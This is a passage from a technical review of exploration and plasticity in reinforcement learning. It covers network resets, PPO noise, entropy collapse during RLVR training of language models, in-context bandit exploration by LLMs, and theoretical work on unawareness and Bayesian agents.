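None of these measures is reliable by itself. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) found that higher values of feature rank, saturated units and weight size each went with more plasticity on some problems and less on others. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) reviews further counterexamples, and *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown.

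Researchers also disagree about whether the damage lasts. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a network can enter a region where learning is slow and later leave it, whereas Dohare and colleagues call the loss of diversity among units irreversible.

### Can lost plasticity narrow behaviour?

With ε-greedy exploration, the rate of random actions doesn't depend on the network, so an agent can lose plasticity and still explore as often as before. Losing plasticity is riskier if the network determines how the agent explores.

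Klein and colleagues describe failed runs of a camera-based robot controller whose last step uses the function tanh to keep each action between −1 and 1. The network pushed its actions close to these limits, where tanh is almost flat. At an action of 0.99, the slope is only 0.02, so very little of the training signal gets through, and the agent can hardly learn to stop repeating extreme actions.

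*Generalizing Consistency Policy to Visual RL with Prioritized Proximal Experience Regularization* (2024) links a larger share of dormant units to "lazy" actions and inactive behaviour. This is a correlation, and the inactivity could instead cause the dormancy, since an agent that barely moves gives its network less varied input.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. An agent explores a U-shaped maze without reward, heading for places where its value estimates are uncertain. Each visit reduces the uncertainty there, so the most informative destination keeps changing and the network has to keep learning. When the network's weights were never reset, the share of dormant units grew and exploration eventually stalled. Soft resets, which mix the current weights with random ones, helped the agent cover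 more of the maze, and stronger resets helped more.

This is good evidence that an agent guided by learned uncertainty needs plasticity to keep exploring, but it doesn't prove that restored learning accounts for the whole improvement. The resets also changed the exploration policy's weights directly, and that change alone could have sent the agent somewhere new.

### Exploration noise as a rival explanation

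Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues argue in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that fading exploration contributed substantially to the ant's failure. PPO usually controls a robot by choosing an average action and adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, which tends to shrink during training.

A smaller σ makes the agent's behaviour less varied, and it also affects learning. The gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the average action μ is

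(action − μ) / σ²,

and since the action typically differs from μ by about σ, the gradient's size is about 1/σ. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about ten times larger. The curvature of the objective grows like 1/σ², or a hundredfold, so a training step that used to be safe can overshoot. Grieco and colleagues proved versions of these relationships for PPO and found similar exponents when they repeatedly reset σ during training.

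They then repeated the ant experiment with 100 runs per method and recorded σ. Standard PPO's noise collapsed along with its reward, while L2 regularisation kept σ from collapsing. When they made standard PPO follow the σ of the L2 runs, without the L2 penalty, it earned about as much reward as those runs. The final policies also performed equally well with the noise switched off. Continual backpropagation did 20% worse in that test, although Dohare and colleagues had ranked it above L2 regularisation. They had ranked policies that still acted with noise, so the difference in how each group measured performance may explain part of the disagreement.

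Another run kept standard PPO's shrinking noise but shrank the training steps in proportion to σ². This prevented the collapse, but reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. Unstable updates therefore explain only part of the failure. The rest could come from less varied data or some remaining difficulty in learning.

Grieco and colleagues go further and claim that σ alone can explain why the existing remedies work. Their experiment shows that keeping σ high is enough to match L2 regularisation on this task. But σ can't explain the results with images, where there is no exploration noise.

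They also tested adaptation by training a robot arm to reach targets, then locking one joint in simulation and continuing training. Resetting σ to its starting value worked much better than any of three entropy settings. On a real arm, the policy trained with the reset scored 0.045 on average over 50 targets, against about −0.01 for the others. They tested only one policy per method on the real arm, so the small p-values they report reflect variation between targets, not between training runs.

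### Adding plasticity without changing behaviour

An ordinary reset changes the agent's actions immediately, so a later improvement may come from new experience as well as from better learning. *DrM* (2023) reports better results from resets that also affect active units than from resetting only dormant ones. The paper suggests that disturbing the active units may have helped exploration, but it doesn't test this separately.

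Plasticity injection, the method that Nikishin, Oh and colleagues designed, avoids the sudden change. It freezes the last layers of the network, h, and adds two identical copies of new, random layers. The output becomes

h(x) + new₁(x) − new₂(x).

Only new₁ continues to learn. The copies start out identical, so they cancel, and the injection doesn't immediately change the agent's predictions. The number of trainable weights also stays the same.

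Nikishin, Oh and colleagues tried giving agents fresh weights on 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. In Phoenix, an agent that had stopped improving doubled its final score. In Assault, the agent stayed stuck at about 2,800 points, where enemies begin to appear from the sides as well as from above. It had learned earlier that shooting left and right was useless, and now it needed to shoot in both directions. Because fresh weights didn't help, the researchers attribute the failure to exploration.

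Judging by eye, they counted 12 games with consistent improvement, 18 with minor improvement, 24 with a negligible effect and three with a negative effect. Lost plasticity was therefore a clear obstacle in only some games. The method separates learning from exploration only at the moment of injection, because an agent that learns better soon behaves differently and so collects different data.

### What a reset erases

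A reset discards what the network learned in the affected layers, and the agent has to relearn it from the replay buffer. SAC recovered within a few thousand steps because its buffer contained all its past experience. Emptying the buffer at each reset greatly reduced performance. In the 57-game experiment, the buffer held only the latest 4 million of 200 million frames, and the best reset settings were among the mildest.

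Soft resets preserve more of what an agent has learned than full resets do. One agent that Klein and colleagues describe keeps about 80% of the old weights in its early layers at each reset. After ten such resets with no learning in between, the old weights would still contribute about 11%. PPO has no long-term buffer to relearn from, so a full reset can erase skills permanently. Klein and colleagues report, however, that well-tuned soft resets work with PPO. Diaz-Bone and colleagues limit the damage by resetting only the parts of the agent that guide exploration and keeping its estimates of task reward.

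In a changing environment, a buffer that helps an agent keep old skills can also make it relearn outdated estimates. Suppose the buffer holds 10,000 trips on road B, 9,000 of them from before the road's rate rose from 0.4 to 0.8. A fresh network that fits all the trips equally well will estimate the rate at 0.44 and still prefer road A, whose rate is 0.6. The reset has restored the network's ability to learn, but the old data still cause belief inertia. Discarding old trips would correct the estimate, but the agent might lose skills it will need again.

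The timing of resets involves a similar conflict. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that plasticity loss is most pronounced very early in training and worse when observations are noisy. It also finds that the drop after each reset shrinks as resets are repeated. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that early loss in the network that estimates values can be irrecoverable, while later loss matters little. These findings favour frequent resets at first and fewer later. But the ant kept losing plasticity as its floor changed, so phasing out resets could leave an agent unprepared for a late change.

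### Separating the two causes

None of these experiments varies exploration and plasticity independently after the environment changes. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* tests every combination of two factors, but those factors are resets and the use of altered copies of training images.

A suitable experiment would train two networks on each of two datasets collected after the new bridge opens. One dataset would contain only trips on the usual routes, and the other would include trips over the bridge. The networks would be the old one and a copy with injected weights, which starts with the same predictions.

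| | Usual routes only | Bridge trips included |
|---|---|---|
| Old network | No information about the bridge | Learns its value only if still plastic |
| Same network with injected weights | No information about the bridge | Should learn its value |

Exploring is enough for the agent if both networks learn equally well from the bridge trips, but not if only the injected network learns.

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that an agent can do much worse when it learns only from another agent's experience, even if it starts as an exact copy of that agent. Because recorded data could cause the same problem, the experiment should measure how well each network predicts the outcomes of new bridge trips, and then let each one drive and collect an equal amount of its own data.

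For PPO, the experimenter would also have to set the noise that generates the data separately from the σ in the update formula. Grieco and colleagues changed both together, so the ant's recovery could have come from more varied experience, gentler updates, or both.

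## Do language models explore too little?

A language model can explore in different ways during and after training. During reinforcement learning, it explores by writing varied answers to the same problem, and the rewards change its weights. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it explores when it picks an option in order to learn from the result, as the dispatcher does by sending a van down road C. Researchers have found too little exploration in both settings, but for different reasons.

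### Learning from answers a program can check

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step it uses a softmax to give every possible token a probability, then draws one according to those probabilities. In reinforcement-learning terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer and provide the reward. Researchers call training a model this way reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

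A common algorithm for it is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO. The model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer gets an advantage of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two answers out of eight are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones have −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model can therefore learn a better method only if that method appears in its own answers.

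This training usually makes the answers less varied. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) both derive how an update changes policy entropy. The change depends on whether the tokens with high advantages were already likely.

| | Advantage above zero | Advantage below zero |
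|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.50. An update that moves 0.05 of probability to the more likely token lowers the entropy to 0.42, while one that moves 0.05 to the less likely token raises it to 0.56.

In practice the first kind of update dominates, because a model that can already do some mathematics tends to give high probabilities to the right tokens. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. Petrenko and colleagues add that repeated updates on the same answers make entropy fall faster. Using fresh answers for every update slows the decline but doesn't prevent it.

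### Entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models (models that had not yet had any reinforcement learning) on mathematics and programming. The models came from four families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

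They found that a simple formula fitted the results closely:

R = −a e^H + b,

where R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average entropy per token on training problems, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and type of task. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, accuracy is 0.34 at an entropy of 0.6 and 0.48 at an entropy of 0.1. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a, or 0.5. A model with an entropy of 0.1 therefore has only about two percentage points left to gain.

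According to Leon Ericsson's summary of the paper (2025), constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 to within about one percentage point. The constants also stayed about the same whichever training algorithm the researchers used.

The formula applies to training that does nothing to preserve entropy, and its ceiling isn't a limit on what the model could learn by other methods. The close fit also doesn't prove that lost entropy causes the plateau. Accuracy rises and entropy falls during training, so the two would be correlated even if the model stopped improving for another reason, such as running out of problems it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

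Petrenko and colleagues provide some evidence that entropy matters while the model is still learning. Runs with low entropy throughout training ended with lower accuracy, but runs whose entropy differed only near the end had nearly the same accuracy. This would make sense if varied answers help the model discover methods and become less useful once it has found them.

### Making room for unlikely tokens

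One remedy changes the limit that PPO and GRPO place on increases in a token's probability. These algorithms stop raising the probability once it passes 1.2 times the value it had when the model wrote the answers. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, points out that this limit mainly restricts unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012, while one at 0.9 can never reach the limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1.

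DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28, a change called Clip-Higher. It leaves the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. If the limits were exact and a token's probability rose by the maximum allowed after every new batch of answers, it would take 22 batches to climb from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old upper limit and 16 under the new one.

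Clip-Higher raised entropy but improved accuracy only modestly. The DAPO paper added its changes one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Clip-Higher raised the score from 36% to 38%, while all the changes together raised it from 30% to 50%. The largest single gain, eight points, came from replacing problems on which the model's answers were all correct or all wrong. Each gain may depend on the order of the changes.

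Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding can have the opposite effect to Clip-Higher. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits before it compares new and old probabilities. Converting the difference of the logarithms back into a ratio enlarges upward errors more than downward ones, so the ratio is too high on average. Tokens that should become more likely then reach the upper limit too soon. The researchers report that numerical fixes alone produced record scores of 79% and 71% on the two test sets of AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate simulated apps.

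Cui and colleagues instead limit the updates that reduce entropy most. Their KL-Cov method finds the tokens that contribute most to the positive covariance and penalises the model for changing their probabilities. Clip-Cov picks a few high-covariance tokens at random and leaves them out of the update. Cui and colleagues found that a standard entropy bonus didn't work well in this setting.

verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, gives their scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table shows plain averages of the seven scores, which differ from the published averages by up to 1.3 points.

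| Method | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 |

Preserving entropy didn't help on every benchmark. Clip-Higher raised the larger model's AIME 2024 score from 21.8 to 35.6 but lowered its score on MATH-500, a set of easier problems, from 84.2 to 77.2.

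These methods protect exploration while the task stays the same. Petrenko and colleagues also report that models trained with their own methods, which adjust the limits or the advantages to keep entropy near a target, still learned well when training moved to a new environment. This result is more relevant to changing environments, but either more varied answers or better plasticity could explain it.

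### Does training find new solutions?

The loss of variety matters less if training also teaches the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Researchers test for this by giving the model many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

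Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time but never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model on A | Base model on B | Base model's average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solve more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given many. They found this in mathematics, programming and problems with images, for models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. With the largest model, on the Minerva benchmark, the base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained one when each had 128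 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

With so many attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution was correctly reasoned. The results were similar in programming, where lucky guesses are unlikely because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

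They conclude that the training they studied makes existing solutions more likely and doesn't create new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, though this check used only two problems.

Lower entropy explains only part of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, a setting that evens out token probabilities without retraining, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding randomness after training doesn't restore the lost solutions, probably because random choices are unlikely to reproduce a particular sequence of steps.

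*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model solves only rarely. If the model writes eight answers to problem B, all eight are wrong with probability 0.98⁸, or 85%, so B usually has no influence on the update. Meanwhile, updates for other problems keep changing the same weights. In a test with 3,000 problems, ordinary GRPO lost solutions to problems of this kind. The paper's remedy trains normally on problems that the base model solves often enough and keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the rest. This preserved the rare solutions, but it isn't designed to find new ones.

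### The case for longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, dispute the conclusion that training only makes a model favour solutions it can already produce. They trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and report that it beat its base model across a wide range of pass@k tests and solved some tasks that the base model failed in every attempt. According to Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, also titled *ProRL*, they attribute earlier negative results to training runs of no more than a few hundred steps and to too much reliance on subjects such as mathematics, on which base models have already been heavily trained.

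*Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report, describes such a training run. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 tasks from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. As training went on, this penalty increasingly held back useful changes, so they periodically replaced the reference with a more recent copy. They also used an upper clipping limit of 1.4 and a high sampling temperature, but found that the high temperature alone only delayed the fall in entropy.

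Average pass@1 rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% in logic puzzles. Graphcore Research reports the same pattern for pass@128, which rose most where the base model was weak and little where it was already strong. Both sides could therefore be right about the tasks they studied most.

But even 128 failures don't prove that a solution is new. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from longer training stalled or even began to reverse after thousands of steps. NVIDIA then sampled more answers per problem. With 512 answers instead of eight, the chance of finding no correct solution to problem B falls from 85% to about 0.003%.

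A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity*, questions whether pass@k is the right measure. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raised the success rate per step to 99%, the model would complete the task 82% of the time. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the base model could already solve the task, even though in practice users could rely on it to do so only after training.

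Training on that task alone wouldn't achieve this, because the model would almost never produce a correct answer to learn from. It would first need to practise the steps on shorter tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that the problems that most require new methods give no reward, so training needs some outside structure before the model can learn from them. The paper proposes a curriculum for this purpose and claims that it can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

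There is therefore good evidence that ordinary GRPO narrows what a model can solve, at least for the models and training lengths in these experiments. This doesn't establish a limit for reinforcement learning in general. Cui, Yue and their colleagues studied models with at most 32 billion parameters, and *DAPO* notes that developers of leading models don't publish important details of their training.

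### Choosing roads from a prompt

After training, a language model can still learn within a conversation, because earlier results become part of the text it reads. Suppose the dispatcher lets a model choose each van's road. In each prompt, the dispatcher lists which road each earlier van took and whether it arrived on time, then asks which road to use next. The model's weights don't change, so it can't use these results in a new conversation that doesn't include the list.

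This makes the model a bandit agent. In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) asked how well such agents explore. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the same question with bandits and tic-tac-toe in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, and examined three ways models fail.

The first is greediness, which leads models into the same traps as any other greedy agent. The second is frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the prompt. If the prompt lists five vans on road A, four of them on time, and 30 on road B, 12 of them on time, a greedy model picks A and a model with frequency bias picks B. The third is a gap between knowing and doing. A model may correctly work out that it should try road C but still answer with road A.

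Frequency bias could be especially harmful after a change. By the time road B improves, the prompt is filled with a long record of vans on road A. A model with this bias would keep choosing A, adding to that record each time. This is an expected consequence of the bias, not a result that Schmied and colleagues report.

They also found that training reduced these failures. When they fine-tuned the models with reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning, the models explored more and acted more often on what they knew. Reinforcement learning can therefore increase exploration within a task, even though it often makes a model's answers to mathematics problems less varied. The difference probably arises because trying an uncertain arm in a bandit task can lead to higher rewards later, so training can reinforce exploring as a skill.

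The prompt can also influence how a model explores. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) describes an algorithm whose prompt lists past actions and rewards and instructs the model to choose between exploring and exploiting. Alternatively, an ordinary bandit algorithm can make that choice with help from the language model. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) covers systems in which the model supplies initial estimates for a new environment, so the bandit algorithm needs to explore less.

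### Testing a model with a reversal

A greedy choice in an unchanging bandit task doesn't show how a model would respond if the rewards changed. To test that, an experimenter could give the model a record in which 48 of 80 vans on road A and 8 of 20 vans on road B arrived on time, then raise road B's on-time rate from 0.4 to 0.8 without telling the model.

In one version, the model chooses every van itself. If it never tries B again, it can't discover the change. In the other, the experimenter adds ten new results from B to the record, eight of them on time. B's overall on-time rate is then 16 out of 30, or 0.53, still below A's 0.6. A model that averages the whole record stays with A, while one that gives more weight to recent results switches to B. A model that switches only in the second version can use new evidence but doesn't look for it. If a model stays with A in both versions, the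 likely cause is belief inertia, though frequency bias could have the same effect.

The test also needs runs in which B doesn't change, because otherwise a model that switches after any short lucky streak would appear to adapt well. If B's success rate were still 0.4, the chance of at least eight successes in ten would be only about 1 in 80, so switching is reasonable in this example. Switching after three successes in four would be much less reasonable, because the chance of that would be about 1 in 6.

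### What low entropy says about a deployed model

A model whose entropy collapsed in training can still explore well when it chooses roads, because policy entropy measures how random the next token is, and exploration doesn't require randomness. A UCB agent has zero entropy whenever one arm has the highest score, yet it keeps exploring however long it runs. A language model that had learned a similar rule could choose the right road to test with almost no randomness. High entropy doesn't guarantee exploration either, since a model could word its explanation differently each time and still always choose road A.

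Entropy also falls at different rates on different subjects. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the entropy of models on the prompts themselves and found that it fell more slowly for prompts outside the training subject. Low entropy on mathematics problems may therefore overstate how much the model has narrowed on other subjects.

The same paper found that models with a more severe collapse were also more poorly calibrated, so their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right. This could harm exploration in a conversation, because an overconfident model might dismiss road C after five vans. To test this, researchers would have to give the same model bandit problems before and after the collapse.

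Bandit results also go out of date as developers release new models. Schmied and colleagues changed how much their models explored by fine-tuning them, so a newer model with different training may explore more, or be greedier, on the same test. A bandit result applies to a particular model, prompt, and number of arms and rounds, and researchers need to repeat the test before applying the result to a current model.

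## Can exploration reveal possibilities the agent has never represented?

A language model that switches to road B in the reversal test has detected a change in an option it was given at the start. Suppose the city also has a tunnel that would get 90% of vans through on time, but the dispatcher has never heard of it, so the prompt doesn't mention it. The model could test roads A and B indefinitely without learning about the tunnel.

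### Three kinds of ignorance

The dispatcher may not know the value of an action on the list, as with road C after five vans. He or she may also miss a change in a listed action, as when the city widens road B after most vans have stopped using it. An action or outcome that is missing from the dispatcher's model altogether, like the tunnel, is called an unknown unknown.

We can easily calculate how much exploration helps with a missed change. Suppose the list has ten roads and the dispatcher picks one at random for 5% of vans. Each road then gets an exploratory van with probability 0.005 per round. If a neglected road improves for 200 rounds and then worsens, the chance that no exploratory van uses it in that time is 0.995^200, or about 37%. Exploring with 10% of vans lowers this chance to 13%, and with 20% to 2%. These figures are optimistic, because a single van reveals little about a road's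 on-time rate.

The same calculation doesn't work for the tunnel, because 0.005 is one road's share of the exploration and the tunnel has no share. The chance of missing it is therefore 1 at any exploration rate and over any number of rounds. UCB and Thompson sampling don't help either, since an arm must be in the agent's records before it can have a bonus or a probability distribution. The chance of finding the tunnel depends on how new roads get onto the list, which the exploration rate doesn't describe.

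Not knowing about a state is less of a problem for an agent than not knowing about an action. A van that takes a familiar turn may arrive at a market square the dispatcher didn't know about. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) point out in *MDPs with Unawareness* that standard methods can handle new states if the agent knows its possible actions, because it can add each state to its model on arrival. But an agent can't deliberately take an action it is unaware of.

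Whether an action is missing also depends on how finely the agent describes its actions. Every route through the city, including the tunnel, is a sequence of steering movements that a driver already knows. A van turning at random might eventually enter the tunnel, although the chance could be as small as that of finding the treasure in DeepSea. Halpern and colleagues describe a new video-game player who thinks only the arrow keys matter and doesn't realise that eye movements in front of the webcam also control the game.

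### An action for finding new actions

Halpern and colleagues extend the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an environment with states. An MDP specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state, and the rewards. In their version, called an MDP with unawareness, the agent at first knows only some of the actions. It also has a special "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. For the dispatcher, exploring in this sense could mean studying a map or asking drivers for suggestions.

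The key quantity is D(j, t), the probability that attempt number t reveals a new action if j actions are still missing and all earlier attempts have failed. How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each place they rule out. Someone looking for a mathematical proof may become less hopeful after each failure, because there may be no proof to find. If the agent tests possible actions at random, D stays constant.

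Suppose one action is missing, and the chance of discovering it is 1/t² on attempts t = 2, 3, 4 and so on. The chance that every attempt up to n fails is

(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) … (1 − 1/n²) = (n + 1) / 2n,

which never falls below one half. If the chance of discovery is 1/t instead, the product is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/n) = 1/n,

which falls to zero, so the agent eventually finds the action with probability 1.

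| Last attempt | Chance of no discovery with 1/t² | Chance of no discovery with 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |

Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent can learn to act nearly optimally if the sum of D(1, t) over all attempts is infinite. If the sum is finite, and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee this. Exploration schedules also depend on whether a sum is finite or infinite, but a designer can fix a schedule by making the agent explore more. When the sum of D(1, t) is finite, the agent may spend every round exploring and still fail.

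Knowing what the missing action is worth doesn't help. In the 1/t² example, the dispatcher may know that exactly one route is missing and that it would get 90% of vans through on time. If the best listed road gets 60% through on time, the dispatcher's expected long-run rate still can't exceed 75%, the average of the two.

An infinite sum may also grow too slowly to be useful. With a discovery chance of 1/t, the agent needs about 100 attempts to be 99% sure of success. With a chance of 1/(t ln t), starting at t = 3, the sum is still infinite, but by a rough calculation the agent would need about 10^36 attempts.

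Halpern and colleagues also give an algorithm, URMAX, that extends R-max to unknown actions. In each state it repeats the explore action until the discovery chances add up to a target, then assumes nothing is left to find there. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, for example, 461 failures in a row leave about a 1% chance that the agent has missed something. URMAX doesn't need to know how many actions exist, because it starts with a guess and keeps raising it.

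One of their examples is learning to fly a helicopter, which has four control dimensions. With ten settings for each, there are 10,000 combinations. If only one is useful, the agent needs about 46,000 random tests to be 99% sure of finding it. A humanoid robot may have more than 20 joints. With 20 joints and three positions for each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, and the same search takes about 16 billion tests. The sum is infinite in both cases, but only the helicopter search is practical. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) applies the framework to robots.

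The framework only works if the agent realises that it may be unaware of something, since otherwise it has no reason to use the explore action. The algorithm also takes the discovery probabilities as given, although an agent facing an unfamiliar problem would rarely know them. The framework assumes that the set of useful actions is fixed, so its guarantee doesn't cover a tunnel that opens after the agent has stopped searching.

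### How a prior can stop a Bayesian agent from exploring

An agent could also start with a model that leaves nothing out. AIXI, an idealised agent defined by Marcus Hutter, comes close by giving some prior probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, with more probability for shorter programs. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers can use it to ask whether an agent with such a broad model would explore enough.

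Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI doesn't always perform optimally, and extended the result to any fixed prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any chosen policy by assigning a high probability to disaster if the agent deviates.

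Suppose the dispatcher starts out 91% sure that sending a van anywhere except road A would permanently end all deliveries. Road A earns 0.6 per van. The expected reward from leaving it is at most 0.09, even if the dispatcher is sure every van would arrive on time in the other 9% of cases. The dispatcher therefore stays on A. Vans on A produce the same results whether or not the belief is true, so the 91% never changes. If A's expected reward fell below 0.09, the dispatcher might take the risk.

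Leike and Hutter prove that such a prior can keep AIXI on any bandit arm that has a positive expected reward. It can also make AIXI follow a rule that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half the bits right. AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but not those of the actions it avoids. An important exception is an environment with states in which the agent can recover from every mistake, provided the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes.

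Leike and Hutter themselves call the dogmatic prior unnatural, though they also explain that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. But an agent can stop exploring even with a much milder prior, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give an example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

For the dispatcher, road A always earns 0.5, and a ferry earns 0 until some unknown round, then 1 in every round after that. The dispatcher thinks there is a one-in-two chance that the ferry will never improve and a one-in-four chance that it is already good. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the ferry immediately is worthwhile because it raises the expected average reward from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if the dispatcher tries the ferry in round 100 and it still earns nothing, the chance that it will ever improve, given the dispatcher's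 prior, is only 1 in 103. Another trial would almost certainly lose 0.05 on the same scale, while the expected gain is at most about 0.005.

The dispatcher therefore never tries the ferry again. If the ferry improves in round 150, the dispatcher earns half the available reward from then on. The dispatcher's model included the possibility of this change, so representing a possibility doesn't ensure that the agent will check for it.

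Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, point out that Bayesian agents can fail to eventually act optimally, even when they consider only a finite number of deterministic environments and give each some probability. They propose an optimistic agent, which gives more attention to the favourable possibilities that its evidence hasn't ruled out. For a finite set of environments, this agent eventually acts optimally.

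### What asymptotic optimality demands

Asymptotic optimality is a standard that doesn't depend on the prior. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines two versions. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its expected future reward and the best possible one shrinks to zero in every environment of a given class. The weak version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero, so the agent can keep exploring at a decreasing rate.

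The paper proves that, for all reasonable ways of discounting, no agent can meet the strong standard in every deterministic computable environment. Leike and Hutter therefore listed the standard as impossible in 2015. However, the proof covers only agents that never act at random. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) described a randomised agent, Inq. If its horizon is bounded, Inq meets the strong standard in all computable environments, including those with random outcomes. It is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

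Simpler exploration rules fail because an opportunity may be rare. Suppose the ferry leaves only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and an ε-greedy agent explores with probability 1/t in round t. Its chances of exploring in those rounds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so on average it explores in only one of them, and there is about a 29% chance that it explores in none. A slower decline in ε would solve this example, but the same problem would return if the ferry left even more rarely.

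Asymptotic optimality compares the agent's reward with the best reward available from its current position, not from where it started. If the dispatcher sends the whole fleet over a weak bridge and loses it, the best possible reward from then on is zero. The dispatcher also earns zero, so it counts as optimal. Regret over the whole run does include the loss. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) notes that worst-case regret grows in proportion to time when traps are possible. To prove a better bound, it assumes that the agent can recover from mistakes.

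### Rewards for novelty and surprise

Designers can also give an agent an extra reward for reaching something new. A novelty bonus might be 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits to a state. A curiosity bonus is usually the error in the agent's prediction of what it will observe next. Such bonuses can lead an agent through a long series of unrewarding moves towards an unfamiliar region that random actions would rarely reach.

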